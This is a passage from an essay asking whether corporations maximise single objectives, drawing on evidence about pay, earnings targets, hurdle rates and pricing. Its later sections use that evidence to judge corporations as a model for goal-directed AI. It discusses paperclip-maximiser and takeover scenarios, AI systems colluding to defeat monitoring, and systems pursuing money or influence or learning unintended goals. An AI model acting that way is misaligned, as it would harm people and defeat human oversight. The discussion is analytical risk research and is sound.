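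The operating goals guard against paying Musk for a share price that investors have got wrong. They also show how much growth investors already expected. In September 2025, when the board proposed the new award, Tesla was worth about $1 trillion, or 77 times its EBITDA of $13 billion. Reaching both of the highest goals would raise EBITDA about thirtyfold but market value only eight and a half times, leaving Tesla worth 21 times its EBITDA. Meeting the profit forecasts built into the September 2025 price would not earn Musk the whole award.

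The operating goals in Musk's Tesla pay award don't ensure that he is rewarded only when Tesla becomes more profitable. Each part of the award requires Tesla to meet a market-value goal and one operating goal. For some parts, the operating goal could be delivering a million robots or signing up ten million subscribers, even if neither made money. EBITDA can also rise when a company invests badly. If Tesla spent 100 on a machine that brought in 20 a year for four years, it would lose at least 20 overall, but EBITDA would be 20 higher in each of those years.

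Other terms discourage short-term thinking. According to R&D World, market value has to reach each level on both a 30-day and a six-month average, and Musk must wait seven and a half to ten years for the shares to vest. A brief spike in the price would not count, and although a longer bubble could increase the number of shares Musk receives, their value would depend on the price after the bubble burst.

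The awards are consistent with pursuing market value and treating profit and products as evidence that the value is real. But because they are terms of employment, they are better evidence of what the board wanted to reward than of what Musk is trying to achieve. Keeping Musk was another reason for the board to offer the 2025 award. Tesla's directors wrote in a letter to shareholders that they could not risk losing him while companies were competing over AI. Verdict reports that Musk had indicated he might leave without assurances about voting power and payment for past work. The award could add up to 12% of Tesla's voting shares to those he already had, so someone in his position would have asked for much the same thing whether they wanted control of the company or money.

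### AI companies and the price of growth

Stein quotes a joke among analysts of high-technology start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Investors in the leading AI companies also look well beyond current earnings. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so it spent roughly $2 for every $1 of revenue.

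A sale of employees' shares in October 2025 valued OpenAI at $500 billion. Investors who require a 10% return would pay that much for $50 billion a year forever. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Without further growth, OpenAI would need to have no costs and pay all of that revenue to shareholders to justify the 2025 price. The buyers were therefore paying for growth that had not yet happened.

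When investors learn little from profit, managers have more reason to influence the other figures investors use. For AI companies, one of these is revenue, which can be counted in more than one way. In September 2026, many outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, 2026) explained that this figure had been adjusted to include the full value of sales through partners, which is how Anthropic counts them.

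Suppose a customer pays a cloud company 100 to use an AI model, and the cloud company passes 70 to the model's developer. The developer can report revenue of 100 and a cost of 30, or just revenue of 70. Its profit and cash are the same either way. But an investor who values AI companies at ten times their annualised revenue would value OpenAI $200 billion higher using the larger figure. Both methods can be legitimate, but it can mislead investors to compare one company's revenue before the cloud company's share is deducted with another's revenue after it.

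OpenAI's heavy losses are consistent with several objectives. Its managers may believe, as Amazon's did, that spending now will bring in far more cash later. They may be pursuing growth because investors reward it with a higher valuation, whether or not the cash ever arrives. They may think that only the companies with the best models will survive, so that cutting back would be more dangerous than losing money. OpenAI's legal form also lets its directors put its mission ahead of profit, and they could defend expensive research on those grounds.

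Stein's model suggests that these companies are under little pressure to raise this year's profit. But a company that spends twice its revenue needs new money regularly, and the price at which it sells shares determines how much of the company its existing owners keep. Its managers therefore have to care about today's valuation even if their real aim is long-term value or the mission. A manager maximising market value would not turn down growth that investors were willing to pay for, so an AI company that did so because it expected the growth to lose money would give clearer evidence of its aim.

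## Whether firms' decisions fit any single objective

Outsiders rarely learn what growth a company has turned down, but large companies publish their goals. The chief executive or chairman usually states them in a letter to shareholders at the front of the annual report. In *What Purpose Do Corporations Purport*, Rajan, Ramella and Zingales (2023) analysed 8,962 of these letters from the largest American companies, written between 1955 and 2020.

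### Stated goals and executive pay

For each year, the sample covers the 120 largest non-financial companies by revenue and the 30 largest financial companies by assets. The three economists read 4,500 paragraphs to identify those that stated a goal. They then trained a language model to find 13 kinds of goal, from higher profit to philanthropy, in all the letters. In 1955 only a third of the letters stated a goal, and those letters averaged two, so the average across all letters was below one. By 2020 every letter stated a goal and the average was 7.4. In a 2022 draft, Rajan and colleagues counted two goals in 1955 and almost ten in 2020, so the exact figures depend on the method.

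About 14% of the companies stated a goal that concerned shareholders' financial interest, including higher profit and lower costs, in 1955, and 89% did in 1990. Use of the phrase "shareholder value" peaked in 1997, at 59% of the companies with a stated goal, and has since declined. By 2020, 91% of companies also had a broader social goal, such as protecting the environment.

A company with seven stated goals may still have one objective, because six of the goals could be ways of achieving the seventh. A retailer that wants more profit, for example, has good reason to look after its customers. Rajan and colleagues found some support for this idea. Consumer businesses more often named customers as a goal when they faced more competition from imports, and companies in industries with high pay per worker more often named employees.

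Companies seem to state other goals in response to problems. Less profitable companies were more likely to promise shareholder value, and companies with recent environmental penalties were more likely to promise to protect the environment. After 2015, when the opioid epidemic was attracting attention, seven large companies that distributed opioids became more likely to state eight of the 13 goals.

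Stating a goal made little measurable difference to results. Companies that promised shareholder value did not have higher share returns or faster growth in profits or dividends over the next five years, although their assets and sales grew more slowly. Companies with environmental goals scored better on 12 of 37 measures of their policies and procedures, but on only three of 14 measures of outcomes.

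Executive pay changed much less than the letters did. In 2020, 45% of the companies used non-financial measures, such as environmental performance, in setting annual bonuses. Even at those companies, the measures determined only about 4% of top executives' total pay. Rajan and colleagues link about 96% of pay to the share price and other financial results, but that figure must include fixed salaries, which made up 10% to 12% of pay and don't depend on results.

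IR Impact's *Executive pay metrics in S&P 500 shift away from broad ESG criteria* (2026) reports that non-financial measures account for about 30% of short-term incentive pay at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If annual bonuses still make up less than a fifth of top executives' pay, as they did in the earlier study, that 30% comes to only about 5% of total pay.

Boards therefore reward financial results far more than the other goals in the letters. But financial results include several quantities, such as the share price, earnings per share and sales, and a manager can raise one in ways that lower another.

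### What finance executives say they would give up

For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 finance executives about such conflicts in the autumn of 2003. Of these, 78% said they would give up some of their company's value to make its profits smoother. If the company was about to miss an earnings target, 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project, even if the delay slightly reduced the company's value.

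The survey also asked executives about a project that would return 16% at a company whose cost of capital (the return its investors require) was 12%. The project therefore had a positive NPV but would reduce EPS by 10 cents in the current quarter. Analysts were forecasting EPS of $1.90. The executives estimated how likely their company would be to invest in four situations. The table compares their answers with what three simple objectives would imply.

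| EPS without and with the project | Maximise fundamental value | Maximise this quarter's EPS | Only meet the forecast | Average probability of investing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 and $1.90 | Invest | Decline | No reason to decline | 80% |
| $1.90 and $1.80 | Invest | Decline | Decline | 59% |
| $1.80 and $1.70 | Invest | Decline | No reason to decline | 55% |
| $1.40 and $1.30 | Invest | Decline | No reason to decline | 52% |

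None of the three objectives fits the answers. The biggest drop, from 80% to 59%, occurs when investing would make the company miss its forecast, so the forecast matters. Executives who cared only about meeting it, however, would have no reason to turn down the investment if the company was going to miss it anyway. Yet only 12% were more willing to invest in the last situation than in the third.

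Most of the executives seem to weigh the project's value against the missed forecast, so the averages don't seem to be just a mixture of people who each pursue one thing. In the second situation, 18% said their company would certainly invest, 10% said it certainly wouldn't, and the rest chose a probability in between. Some of those in between may just have been unsure how their company would decide.

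The executives believed that investors expect any sound company to find a few extra cents of profit when it needs them, and so treat even a small miss as a sign of hidden problems. If a miss would make the share price fall sharply, giving up a little long-term value to avoid it might be better, at least for shareholders who are about to sell. In *Is It Time to Get Rid of Earnings-per-Share*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the economist Heitor Almeida reports that shares in companies that just meet the forecast return 0.6% more around the day of the announcement than shares in companies that just miss it. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $60 million. A manager maximising today's market value would delay a project worth $20 million to avoid such a loss, provided investors did not notice the delay.

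The penalty may not always be so large. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006) cites a study that found no reward for exactly meeting forecasts in the years after the Enron scandal. The same researchers ran their survey in that period, so some of the executives may have been giving up value to avoid a penalty that had largely disappeared.

Only about one in ten of the executives approached took part, and people do not always do what they say they would. But the interviews and later research are consistent with the executives' answers. One executive worked at a prominent company that had enough money for four very valuable long-term projects but chose only two, because its chief financial officer was worried about missing the next few quarters' targets. Almeida cites evidence that companies about to fall just short of a forecast cut research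 and buy back shares to raise earnings per share, and that the buybacks tend to precede cuts in investment and jobs.

### The returns that companies require

Companies also turn down valuable projects when no forecast is at stake. Managers set a minimum return for new projects, often called a hurdle rate, which can be higher than the cost of capital. A company with a 9% cost of capital and a 15% hurdle rate would reject a project that costs 100 and pays 12 a year forever, although its net present value is 12/0.09 − 100, or about 33.

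*Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) compares the two rates using conference calls in which managers answer questions from investors and analysts. The research team read 74,000 paragraphs from calls between 2002 and 2021 and collected figures for about 2,500 companies in 20 countries. Managers have reason to be accurate on these calls because analysts can check the figures against later results and lawyers can use the calls as evidence.

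Hurdle rates were often well above what managers believed their cost of capital was. Part of the gap arises because many companies leave head-office costs out of their project forecasts and require a higher return to make up for it. If the project in the example used head-office time costing 3 a year, its true income would be 9 a year and its NPV would be zero. Companies that counted all these costs had a much smaller gap, but it did not disappear.

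The slow response of hurdle rates is harder to explain. When a company's estimate of its cost of capital changed by one percentage point, its hurdle rate did not change, on average, within two years. After three to four years it had moved by only about 0.25 points. The two rates moved almost one for one only over periods of more than ten years. Surveys also suggest that hurdle rates rarely change. In a survey John Graham reported in 2022, 41% of American firms had not changed theirs by a percentage point or more in the previous ten years.

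Because the cost of capital fell, the gap at American companies widened by about 2.5 percentage points between 2002 and 2021. When a company's gap was one point wider, its investment rate over the following year was 0.8 points lower. Gormsen and Huber calculate that the wider gap could account for most of the shortfall in American investment since 2002, relative to what economists would expect from companies' high market values.

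Managers argued on the calls that a stable hurdle rate is good for investors because it stops executives from spending cheap money on empire building. This is a reasonable response to an agency problem, since a rule that rejects some good projects may be worth having if it also rejects enough bad ones. Uncertainty can also justify caution, because a company that cannot undo an investment may gain by waiting to learn more. Gormsen and Huber found signs of this, particularly around the 2008–09 financial crisis.

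Neither argument fully explains which companies let the gap between their hurdle rate and their cost of capital widen. Companies with a lot of market power kept their hurdle rates stable while their cost of capital fell. The gap did not widen much at companies with little market power. Gormsen and Huber's explanation is that a high hurdle rate costs a company more when it faces strong competition. If they are right, companies come closest to accepting every project with a positive NPV where competition is strong.

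### Prices, bids and fourth downs

Researchers can sometimes work out what the best decision would have been and compare it with what a firm did. To do this, they need detailed records and a decision simple enough for an outsider to analyse.

Shop prices meet both conditions. Suppose a chain has two stores and sells an item that costs it 2. At a price of 4, the store in a rich area sells 100 and the one in a poor area sells 40. At a price of 3, they sell 120 and 100. The chain earns the most by charging 4 in the rich area, for a profit of 200, and 3 in the poor one, for a profit of 100, which makes 300 in total. If it has to charge the same price in both, it can earn at most 280, by charging 4.

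DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, even though the stores differ widely in customers' incomes and local competition. From data on how sales respond to prices, they estimate that this costs the median chain $16 million of profit a year. In their 2017 draft, they estimated the average chain's loss at 7% of its profit, about the same proportion as in the example.

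Differences in average prices between chains were broadly what profit maximisation would predict, but price differences between stores in the same chain were not.

The best defence of the chains is that setting separate prices for each store has costs the estimate leaves out. A chain would have to set thousands of prices per store, and may not have enough data to know how each store's customers would respond. Customers may also resent paying more than people in the next town. The 2017 draft found most support for the cost of managers' time as an explanation, while the published version emphasises inertia and concern for the brand's image. Chains may be maximising profit if they are avoiding an expensive pricing system, but not if they have simply never reconsidered their habits.

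Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller (2008) studied electricity companies in Texas that had much more reason to get their prices right. These companies bid in an hourly auction to meet last-minute changes in demand for power. Each bid stated how much the company would supply at every price. Hortaçsu and Puller knew roughly what it cost each company to generate power, so they could calculate its most profitable bid.

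The largest seller earned about four-fifths of the extra profit it could have made from the auction. Several small sellers earned less than a fifth. They asked for such high prices that they often failed to sell power they could have generated cheaply. Hortaçsu and Puller attribute the difference to how much money each seller had at stake. A good trading team costs a company about the same however much power it sells, so a small company may not earn enough from better bids to pay for one.

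David Romer (2006) studied professional American football because it offered high stakes and a clear objective. A team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. If it fails, the other team takes over where the ball is. Most teams therefore kick on the fourth down, either to score three points or to send the ball far from their own end of the field. Romer used records of games from 1998 to 2000 to estimate how each choice affected a team's chance of winning.

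Teams kicked about nine times out of ten in situations where trying for the remaining yards was the better choice on average. Romer estimated that better decisions would raise a typical team's chance of winning a game by about two percentage points, or one extra win every three seasons.

This is a small gain, and Romer had to estimate it partly from third downs because teams so rarely gambled on fourth downs. Coaches may also have kicked to protect their jobs, even when it hurt the team, if fans and owners blame a coach more for a failed gamble than for a cautious defeat. But the difficulty of working out the best choice is a poor explanation, since one economist managed it with public records. Teams have gambled on fourth downs much more often since the late 2010s, which suggests that many of the earlier kicks were mistakes that teams could correct. The change still took more than a decade,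 even though teams can watch their competitors and see who wins.

### A test that needs only prices and quantities

These studies all depend on an estimate of what else the firm could have done. The weak axiom of profit maximisation, which the economist Hal Varian set out in the 1980s, avoids this by comparing a firm's choices with one another. The test assumes that any production plan the firm used at one time was also available at other times. A profit maximiser should then never choose a plan that earns less at current prices than a plan it used at another time.

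Suppose a firm sells its output at a price *p* and pays a wage *w*. It makes *y*₁ units with *L*₁ workers on one date, and *y*₂ units with *L*₂ workers on another. Its choices pass the test if

*p*₁*y*₁ − *w*₁*L*₁ ≥ *p*₁*y*₂ − *w*₁*L*₂

and

*p*₂*y*₂ − *w*₂*L*₂ ≥ *p*₂*y*₁ − *w*₂*L*₁.

With more than two dates, every pair has to pass.

Take a firm that always sells its output at 10 a unit. When the wage is 5, it makes 10 units with 12 workers. When the wage rises to 8, it makes 12 units with 14 workers.

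| | Profit from 10 units with 12 workers | Profit from 12 units with 14 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Wage of 5 | 100 − 60 = 40 (chosen) | 120 − 70 = 50 |
| Wage of 8 | 100 − 96 = 4 | 120 − 112 = 8 (chosen) |

The second choice passes because it earned 8 when the other plan would have earned 4. The first choice fails because, at a wage of 5, the firm earned 40, a fifth less than the 50 it would have earned with the other plan.

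Adding the two conditions together shows what went wrong. If the price of output stays the same, they imply that

(*w*₂ − *w*₁)(*L*₂ − *L*₁) ≤ 0.

A profit maximiser whose technology has not changed will therefore never respond to higher wages by hiring more workers. Here the left-hand side is 3 × 2 = 6, so the firm breaks the rule.

The firm's choices don't fit some other simple objectives either. At a wage of 5, the second plan would have brought in more revenue and provided more jobs as well as more profit, so a manager maximising sales or employment would also have chosen it. A satisficing manager who was content with a profit of 40 might not have chosen it.

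The firm could still have been maximising profit if the test's assumptions are wrong:

- The technology may have improved between the two dates, so that 14 workers could not have made 12 units at first.
- The firm may be large enough to affect the price. If selling 12 units on the first date would have lowered the price to 8, the second plan would have earned only 96 − 70, or 26.
- The second plan may have used something that the figures omit, such as a new machine or more of the managers' time.

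A firm can also pass the test without maximising profit. If the firm in the example had responded to the higher wage by making 8 units with 9 workers, it would have earned 8 instead of 4, and both its choices would have passed. But perhaps a better-organised factory could have made 10 units with 10 workers all along, earning 50 at the lower wage and 20 at the higher one. The test can't detect this forgone profit because it compares the firm's choices only with each other.

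### Choosing the quantity afterwards

A defender of the firm that failed the test could say it was maximising something else. Perhaps its managers valued a quiet life, and keeping the factory small was worth 15 to them when wages were low. The first plan then scores 40 + 15, or 55, and beats the second plan's 50. If the firm kept the factory small again next year and lost 30 by doing so, the defender could raise the value of a quiet life to 31.

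Any record of decisions fits some objective. If each option scores 1 when the firm chose it on that date and 0 when it didn't, every decision maximises the score, even if the firm decides everything by tossing a coin. Scoring every option 0 also works, since no option then beats the one the firm chose. Because this is true of all possible behaviour, saying that a firm maximises some objective gives no information about how it behaves and cannot help anyone predict its next decision.

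If the quantity must stay the same over time, the claim that a firm optimises it rules out some patterns of decisions, but often not many. A firm's circumstances are never exactly the same twice, so a defender of the claim can usually explain decisions that look inconsistent by finding a difference that might have mattered. Researchers can test the claim by specifying the quantity before they look at the decisions, or by estimating it from some decisions and using it to predict others.

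Hidden costs are often used to defend the claim that firms maximise profit, and these explanations can be tested. If small electricity companies bid badly because good trading teams are expensive, then companies with more at stake should bid better, as the largest seller did. If retail chains charge uniform prices because setting local prices takes too much work, then they should vary prices more as software reduces that work. If they do not, inertia or concern for the brand becomes a better explanation. If football coaches kick to protect their jobs, then coaches with secure jobs should gamble more.

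The executives who weighed a project's value against a missed forecast could also be maximising one quantity, such as fundamental value minus a fixed penalty for each missed forecast. Researchers could estimate the penalty from a company's decisions in one decade and use it to predict which projects the company would delay in the next. If the predictions were wrong, the company was not maximising that quantity. Researchers could then choose a new penalty to fit the second decade, but they would need decisions from a third decade to test it.

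## Whether corporations are a good comparison for goal-directed AI

Writers who compare corporations with AI seldom specify a quantity in advance and check a company's decisions against it. Most assume that companies maximise profit or growth, and liken them to the paperclip maximiser from a thought experiment, an extremely capable AI system whose designers tell it to make as many paperclips as possible. Because it has no other goal, it eventually turns everything within reach, including its designers, into paperclips.

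### Corporations as slow AIs

In *Dude, you broke the future!*, the text of a December 2017 talk, the science fiction writer Charles Stross (2018) calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and dates the invention of AI to some time between 1553 and 1844. According to Boing Boing's (2017) summary, Stross argues that corporations show what happens when people build machines to pursue one kind of growth above every moral consideration, and that technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are really afraid of the companies they nominally command.

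Another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang, made the comparison in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He began with Elon Musk's example of an AI system that is given the task of picking strawberries and keeps improving itself until it destroys civilisation and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang found it odd that such a clever system would never consider whether its plan was a good idea. But he wrote that machines without that kind of insight already surround us, and "we just call them corporations". *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (2025), a blog post about AI and learning, still uses the comparison, which it takes from Stross.

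A company's need for revenue limits what it can do but does not give it a single goal. Supporters of the comparison sometimes liken revenue to an animal's food, because a company that can't pay its bills will close, whatever its founders hoped to achieve. But animals that need to eat don't spend their lives eating as much as possible, and Alchian pointed out that a firm needs a positive profit to survive, not the highest possible one.

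In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano made a more careful argument, in which he treated profit as a proxy for how well companies give people what they want. Companies can profit by making better products, but also by manipulating customers or capturing regulators. Christiano worried that as AI makes companies better at raising profit, more of that profit will come from manipulation and capture, making it a worse guide to what people want. His argument doesn't depend on any company already maximising profit.

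The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) that Chiang may be right about why technologists fear AI, but that this has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Fusion power plants would work much as stars do, but nobody concludes from this that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one.

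### Speed, strategy and the people inside

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in more detail in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital. He accepts that companies far outperform individuals at work that many people can share. No single engineer, for example, could design an airliner as good as Boeing's. But a company the size of Microsoft that wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010 could have done little better than pick its strongest player. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of players from around the world who voted on each move over the internet.

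A rough calculation shows why extra people help so little with this kind of problem. Suppose the quality of people's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and a company always uses the best idea its staff suggest. On average, the best idea scores about 115 with 10 people, 125 with 100 and 132 with 1,000. This overstates the benefit of adding people, because it assumes that everyone thinks independently and that managers always recognise the best idea.

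Companies also make decisions slowly. They can answer thousands of customers in a day, but a decision that five managers must approve in turn takes at least as long as those managers take to think. Arbital lists several such differences between a company and a paperclip maximiser.

| | Corporation | Paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of thought | Its employees' | Potentially much faster |
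| How it grows | Hires people, who must explain things to one another | Adds computing power or runs more copies of itself |
| How it improves its thinking | Trains staff and changes procedures | Rewrites its own algorithms |
| Conflicts inside | Owners, managers and workers want different things | All copies have the same goal |
| Rivals | Companies and governments whose people are just as clever | Possibly none that can keep up |

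Companies often fail to make even the improvements available to them. Very few let employees bet on whether a product will be ready on time, for example, although such markets can forecast well. Arbital suggests that this is because the results embarrass overconfident managers. It also argues that a person can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following. Examples include the retail chains and Texas electricity sellers that missed out on profit by setting prices poorly.

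The people inside a company also limit what it will do for money. An executive may turn down a profitable plan for fear of prosecution. Having a rival's chief executive murdered might benefit the company, for example, but the managers who arranged it would go to prison. Some companies, such as tobacco firms, have treated outsiders appallingly. But Arbital points out that companies rarely act against the personal interests of all their directors, employees and shareholders at once, and even a tobacco company's staff would presumably refuse to be turned into paperclips.

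This protects insiders better than outsiders, who depend on the insiders' consciences and on the law. The protection also depends on people doing the work. If a company replaced most of its staff with AI agents, it could react faster and fewer people could refuse an order, so it would move some way towards the right-hand column of the table.

The right-hand column describes an imagined system. Software already has some of these advantages, such as exact copying, but this doesn't show that real AI systems will pursue one goal so consistently. A company's official goal is a poor guide to its behaviour, as the difference between what shareholder letters say and what executive pay rewards shows. An AI system's official goal may be no better a guide, because the system can learn a different goal from the one its developers intended.

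### An argument that would also condemn corporations

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses corporations to test a common argument for expecting AI to cause a catastrophe. The argument has three steps:

1. Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, because goal-directed systems are useful.
2. Their goals will probably be disastrous for people. Nobody knows how to specify a safe goal or ensure that a system adopts it. A goal such as maximising a company's revenue might work well until the system had enough influence to pursue it at society's expense.
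3. Systems with bad goals and superior abilities will take control of the future, either suddenly or by gradually gaining power.

Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the argument. Corporations are goal-directed, which is partly why they are useful. Nobody knows how to give them exactly the right goals, and they can do things far beyond any individual's ability. The argument therefore seems to imply that corporations will destroy humanity or take over the world. Corporations cause serious problems, but few people consider them a threat to human survival. Either the argument is wrong or it leaves out something that makes AI more dangerous than a corporation.

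Grace considers whether corporations might be safer because they consist of people, because they aren't clever enough, or because their decisions aren't coherent enough. If so, anyone making the argument about AI has to state the reason and show that AI systems will be different.

The best reason to doubt the comparison is that AI systems could become far more powerful than any company. A company with 100,000 employees employs about one in 80,000 of the world's people. Everyone outside it has the same kind of brain as its employees, and the company gets harder to coordinate as it expands. AI systems have no obvious limits of this kind. Developers can keep making them more capable, and are likely to do so as long as customers want harder problems solved. At some point a system, or a group of systems working together, might be able to overpower everyone else, which no company can do.

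I find this answer convincing as a reason to treat the cases differently, but it changes the argument.

Whether corporations are a good comparison for goal-directed AI depends on how quickly AI systems improve and whether they would cooperate against people. If progress is slow, people may learn to control each generation of systems and use some to monitor others, though these checks could fail if the systems collude.

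Corporations may also seem safer than they are because governments, which are more powerful, restrain them. Governments tax companies, break them up and forbid them to keep nuclear weapons. But governments have themselves fought devastating wars and built nuclear arsenals, so the record of large organisations as a whole is less reassuring than that of companies alone. The record of companies shows that powerful goal-directed organisations can be tolerable when a more powerful authority supervises them, but it is weak evidence about AI systems that no authority can control.

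The evidence on firms' decisions fits the view that corporations are not coherent enough. Grace calls a system a "pseudo-agent" if it pushes towards a goal in many situations but doesn't take every effective opportunity to achieve it. Businesses might prefer AI systems of this kind, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unexpected ways. An AI system trying to make Walmart profitable might plan and forecast like a good manager, but never consider manipulating everybody's brains.

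Critics reply that hard problems require new methods. A system that cures a previously uncured disease must find a new approach, which could include acquiring money or influence. Grace does not claim to have refuted the case for concern, and still considers an AI catastrophe a reasonable worry, though not overwhelmingly likely.

### When a board contradicts itself

Stross and Chiang treat the corporation itself as having a goal, whereas Jensen and Meckling warned against thinking of a firm as a person with its own objective. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List argues that some organisations really are agents. He defines an agent as anything that has beliefs about how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on the two together. Social scientists explain what firms and states do by treating them as agents. List argues that if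 no other explanation works as well, we have a provisional reason to think that these organisations are agents.

List describes group agents as AI systems whose hardware is social rather than electronic. Both take in information from several sources, have to combine it into consistent beliefs, and act on the result. Keeping the beliefs consistent can be difficult. Suppose three directors agree that their company should build a factory if, and only if, demand will grow and the company can keep to its budget. One doubts that demand will grow, another doubts that the company can keep to its budget, and the third thinks both conditions will be met. A majority then accepts each condition, but a majority also opposes building the factory.

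| | Will demand grow? | Can the company keep to its budget? | Should it build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eva | Yes | No | No |
| Finn | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director's views are consistent, the majority views are not, because the board accepts both conditions for building the factory but votes against building it. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* gives an example in which three judges must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or the defendant's confession was forced. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. A majority therefore favours a retrial even though a majority rejects each ground for it.

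The board can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the conditions and accepting the result they imply. It will then build a factory that two of its three directors oppose. With three conditions, it could build one that all three oppose. If Dan doubts only the first condition, Eva only the second and Finn only the third, each condition passes by two votes to one. List and Pettit conclude that a group with consistent views cannot always take the majority's view on every issue. Its views still depend on its members' views, but its view on one issue may depend on what they think about others.

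In the earlier example of owners choosing a crop, votes went round in a cycle because the owners ranked the crops differently. But Dan, Eva and Finn's board could contradict itself even if all three directors were trying to maximise the company's fundamental value. A group of AI models with the same goal could have the same problem when voting on a plan.

Treating the board as an agent can also hide what happened. If the board votes on the conditions, Eva can stop the factory by pretending to think demand will not grow. The board would then look pessimistic about demand in the minutes, even though two of its three directors expected growth. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* looked for evidence of group minds in court rulings by comparing the influence of reasons most judges had supported with that of stated premises only a minority had supported. It found no divergence between the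 court's attitudes and its members'. Courts differ from companies, but the result is a reason not to infer a group mind from the dilemma alone.

Even if companies are agents in List's sense, they need not maximise anything. A company that settles for the first acceptable plan still has beliefs and goals and acts on them. List suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit economists' picture of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does. That may be true of the textbook firm, but the evidence on prices, hurdle rates and earnings targets shows that many real firms differ from it.

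### Vetoes and coherence

Some writers expect capable AI systems to end up maximising a single quantity because of results called coherence theorems. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and an agent that maximises it always chooses the available outcome with the highest number. According to the theorems, roughly, an agent whose choices fit no utility function can be led to waste resources. For example, a company might pay $1 to swap a warehouse for a shop, $1 to swap the shop for an office, and $1 to swap the office for the original warehouse, leaving it with the same building and $3 less.

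Arbital notes that neither companies nor the people in them meet the theorems' conditions. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) argues that even if competition eliminates companies that waste money, the survivors need not have utility functions when several members of a group hold vetoes.

A company could have two founders, one who cares only about profit and one who cares only about jobs, each able to veto any change of plan.

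| Plan | Profit | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 |
| B | 14 | 80 |
| C | 12 | 110 |

The company will move from A to C, because both founders gain. It will not move between A and B, or between B and C, because one founder would always object. No series of changes can return the company to an option it has left, since it accepts only changes that benefit both founders. But no utility function fits its choices. To explain why the company won't switch between A and B, the function would have to give them the same score, and likewise for B and C. A and C would then have the same score too, but the company prefers C to A.

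Wentworth gave financial markets as a real example. Each trader may have a utility function, but what the market as a whole will buy or sell depends on how wealth is divided among the traders. Similarly, a company's choices can depend on how its shares are divided among its owners. When Ann and Ben disagreed about their firm's exposure to the oil price, which plan had the highest weighted score depended on how many shares each of them held.

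Wentworth later withdrew part of this argument. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he co-wrote, shows that people with vetoes can often gain by agreeing not to use them. Suppose the company is equally likely to start with plan A or plan B and will get one chance to change, either from A to B or from B to C.

| | If it starts with A | If it starts with B | Average profit | Average jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
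| Founders keep their vetoes | Stays with A | Stays with B | 12 | 90 |
| Founders give up their vetoes | Switches to B | Switches to C | 13 | 95 |

Both founders do better on average if they give up their vetoes before they know where the company will start. The company then ranks C above B and B above A, which a utility function can represent. In more complicated cases, the members may need to decide by lottery which vetoes to give up. The general claim is that such groups have a reason to keep making these agreements until they act as a single maximiser.

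The founders must be able to make a binding agreement and must have similar expectations. If the founder who cares about jobs thought the company had more than a 60% chance of starting with plan A, they would expect the agreement to reduce the number of jobs and would refuse it. *Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that bets or insurance might overcome it. Many such agreements will never be made in a large company, because its owners and managers change and nobody can list the opportunities that will arise.

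Coherence arguments therefore identify a pressure towards maximising, but as Grace points out, establishing how strong that pressure is takes evidence. It may be stronger for AI systems that can change their own code or make binding agreements with their copies. Even a company that became a complete maximiser might maximise a mixture of profit and jobs rather than profit alone.

### What the record of companies can support

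The history of corporations does not show that an AI system that maximises a single quantity would be safe, because corporations do not maximise a single quantity themselves. They pass up profitable projects, leave prices unchanged for convenience and abandon plans that their managers find distasteful. People often infer that maximising AI systems should be manageable because we have lived with profit-maximising corporations for centuries and become much richer. This would be useful evidence if corporations really were single-quantity optimisers.

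The opposite inference, that runaway optimisers already control the economy, fails for the same reason. Corporations have done great harm, but harm is not evidence of maximisation. Enron's managers, for example, hurt other people but also ruined their own company. Showing that corporations are dangerous also would not show that AI is safe. Arbital objects that calling corporations "the real danger" changes the subject unless one first argues that AI is harmless or unlikely to become very powerful.

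An AI system with several goals and some bad habits could also do enormous damage if it were powerful enough. People have driven many species to extinction without maximising anything, so the fact that companies do not maximise one quantity is no reason to worry less about AI.

The record of companies is most relevant to AI systems that, like companies, have several loosely defined goals, human supervision and rivals of similar ability. The record is somewhat reassuring about these systems, but it also contains many examples of what can go wrong.

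### Lessons about proxies and delegation

The most useful parts of the comparison do not require companies to maximise anything. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, where an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it pursues goals consistent with the interests of everyone it affects. The comparison often conflates the two, and companies can fail at either.

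| | Company | AI system |
|---|---|---|
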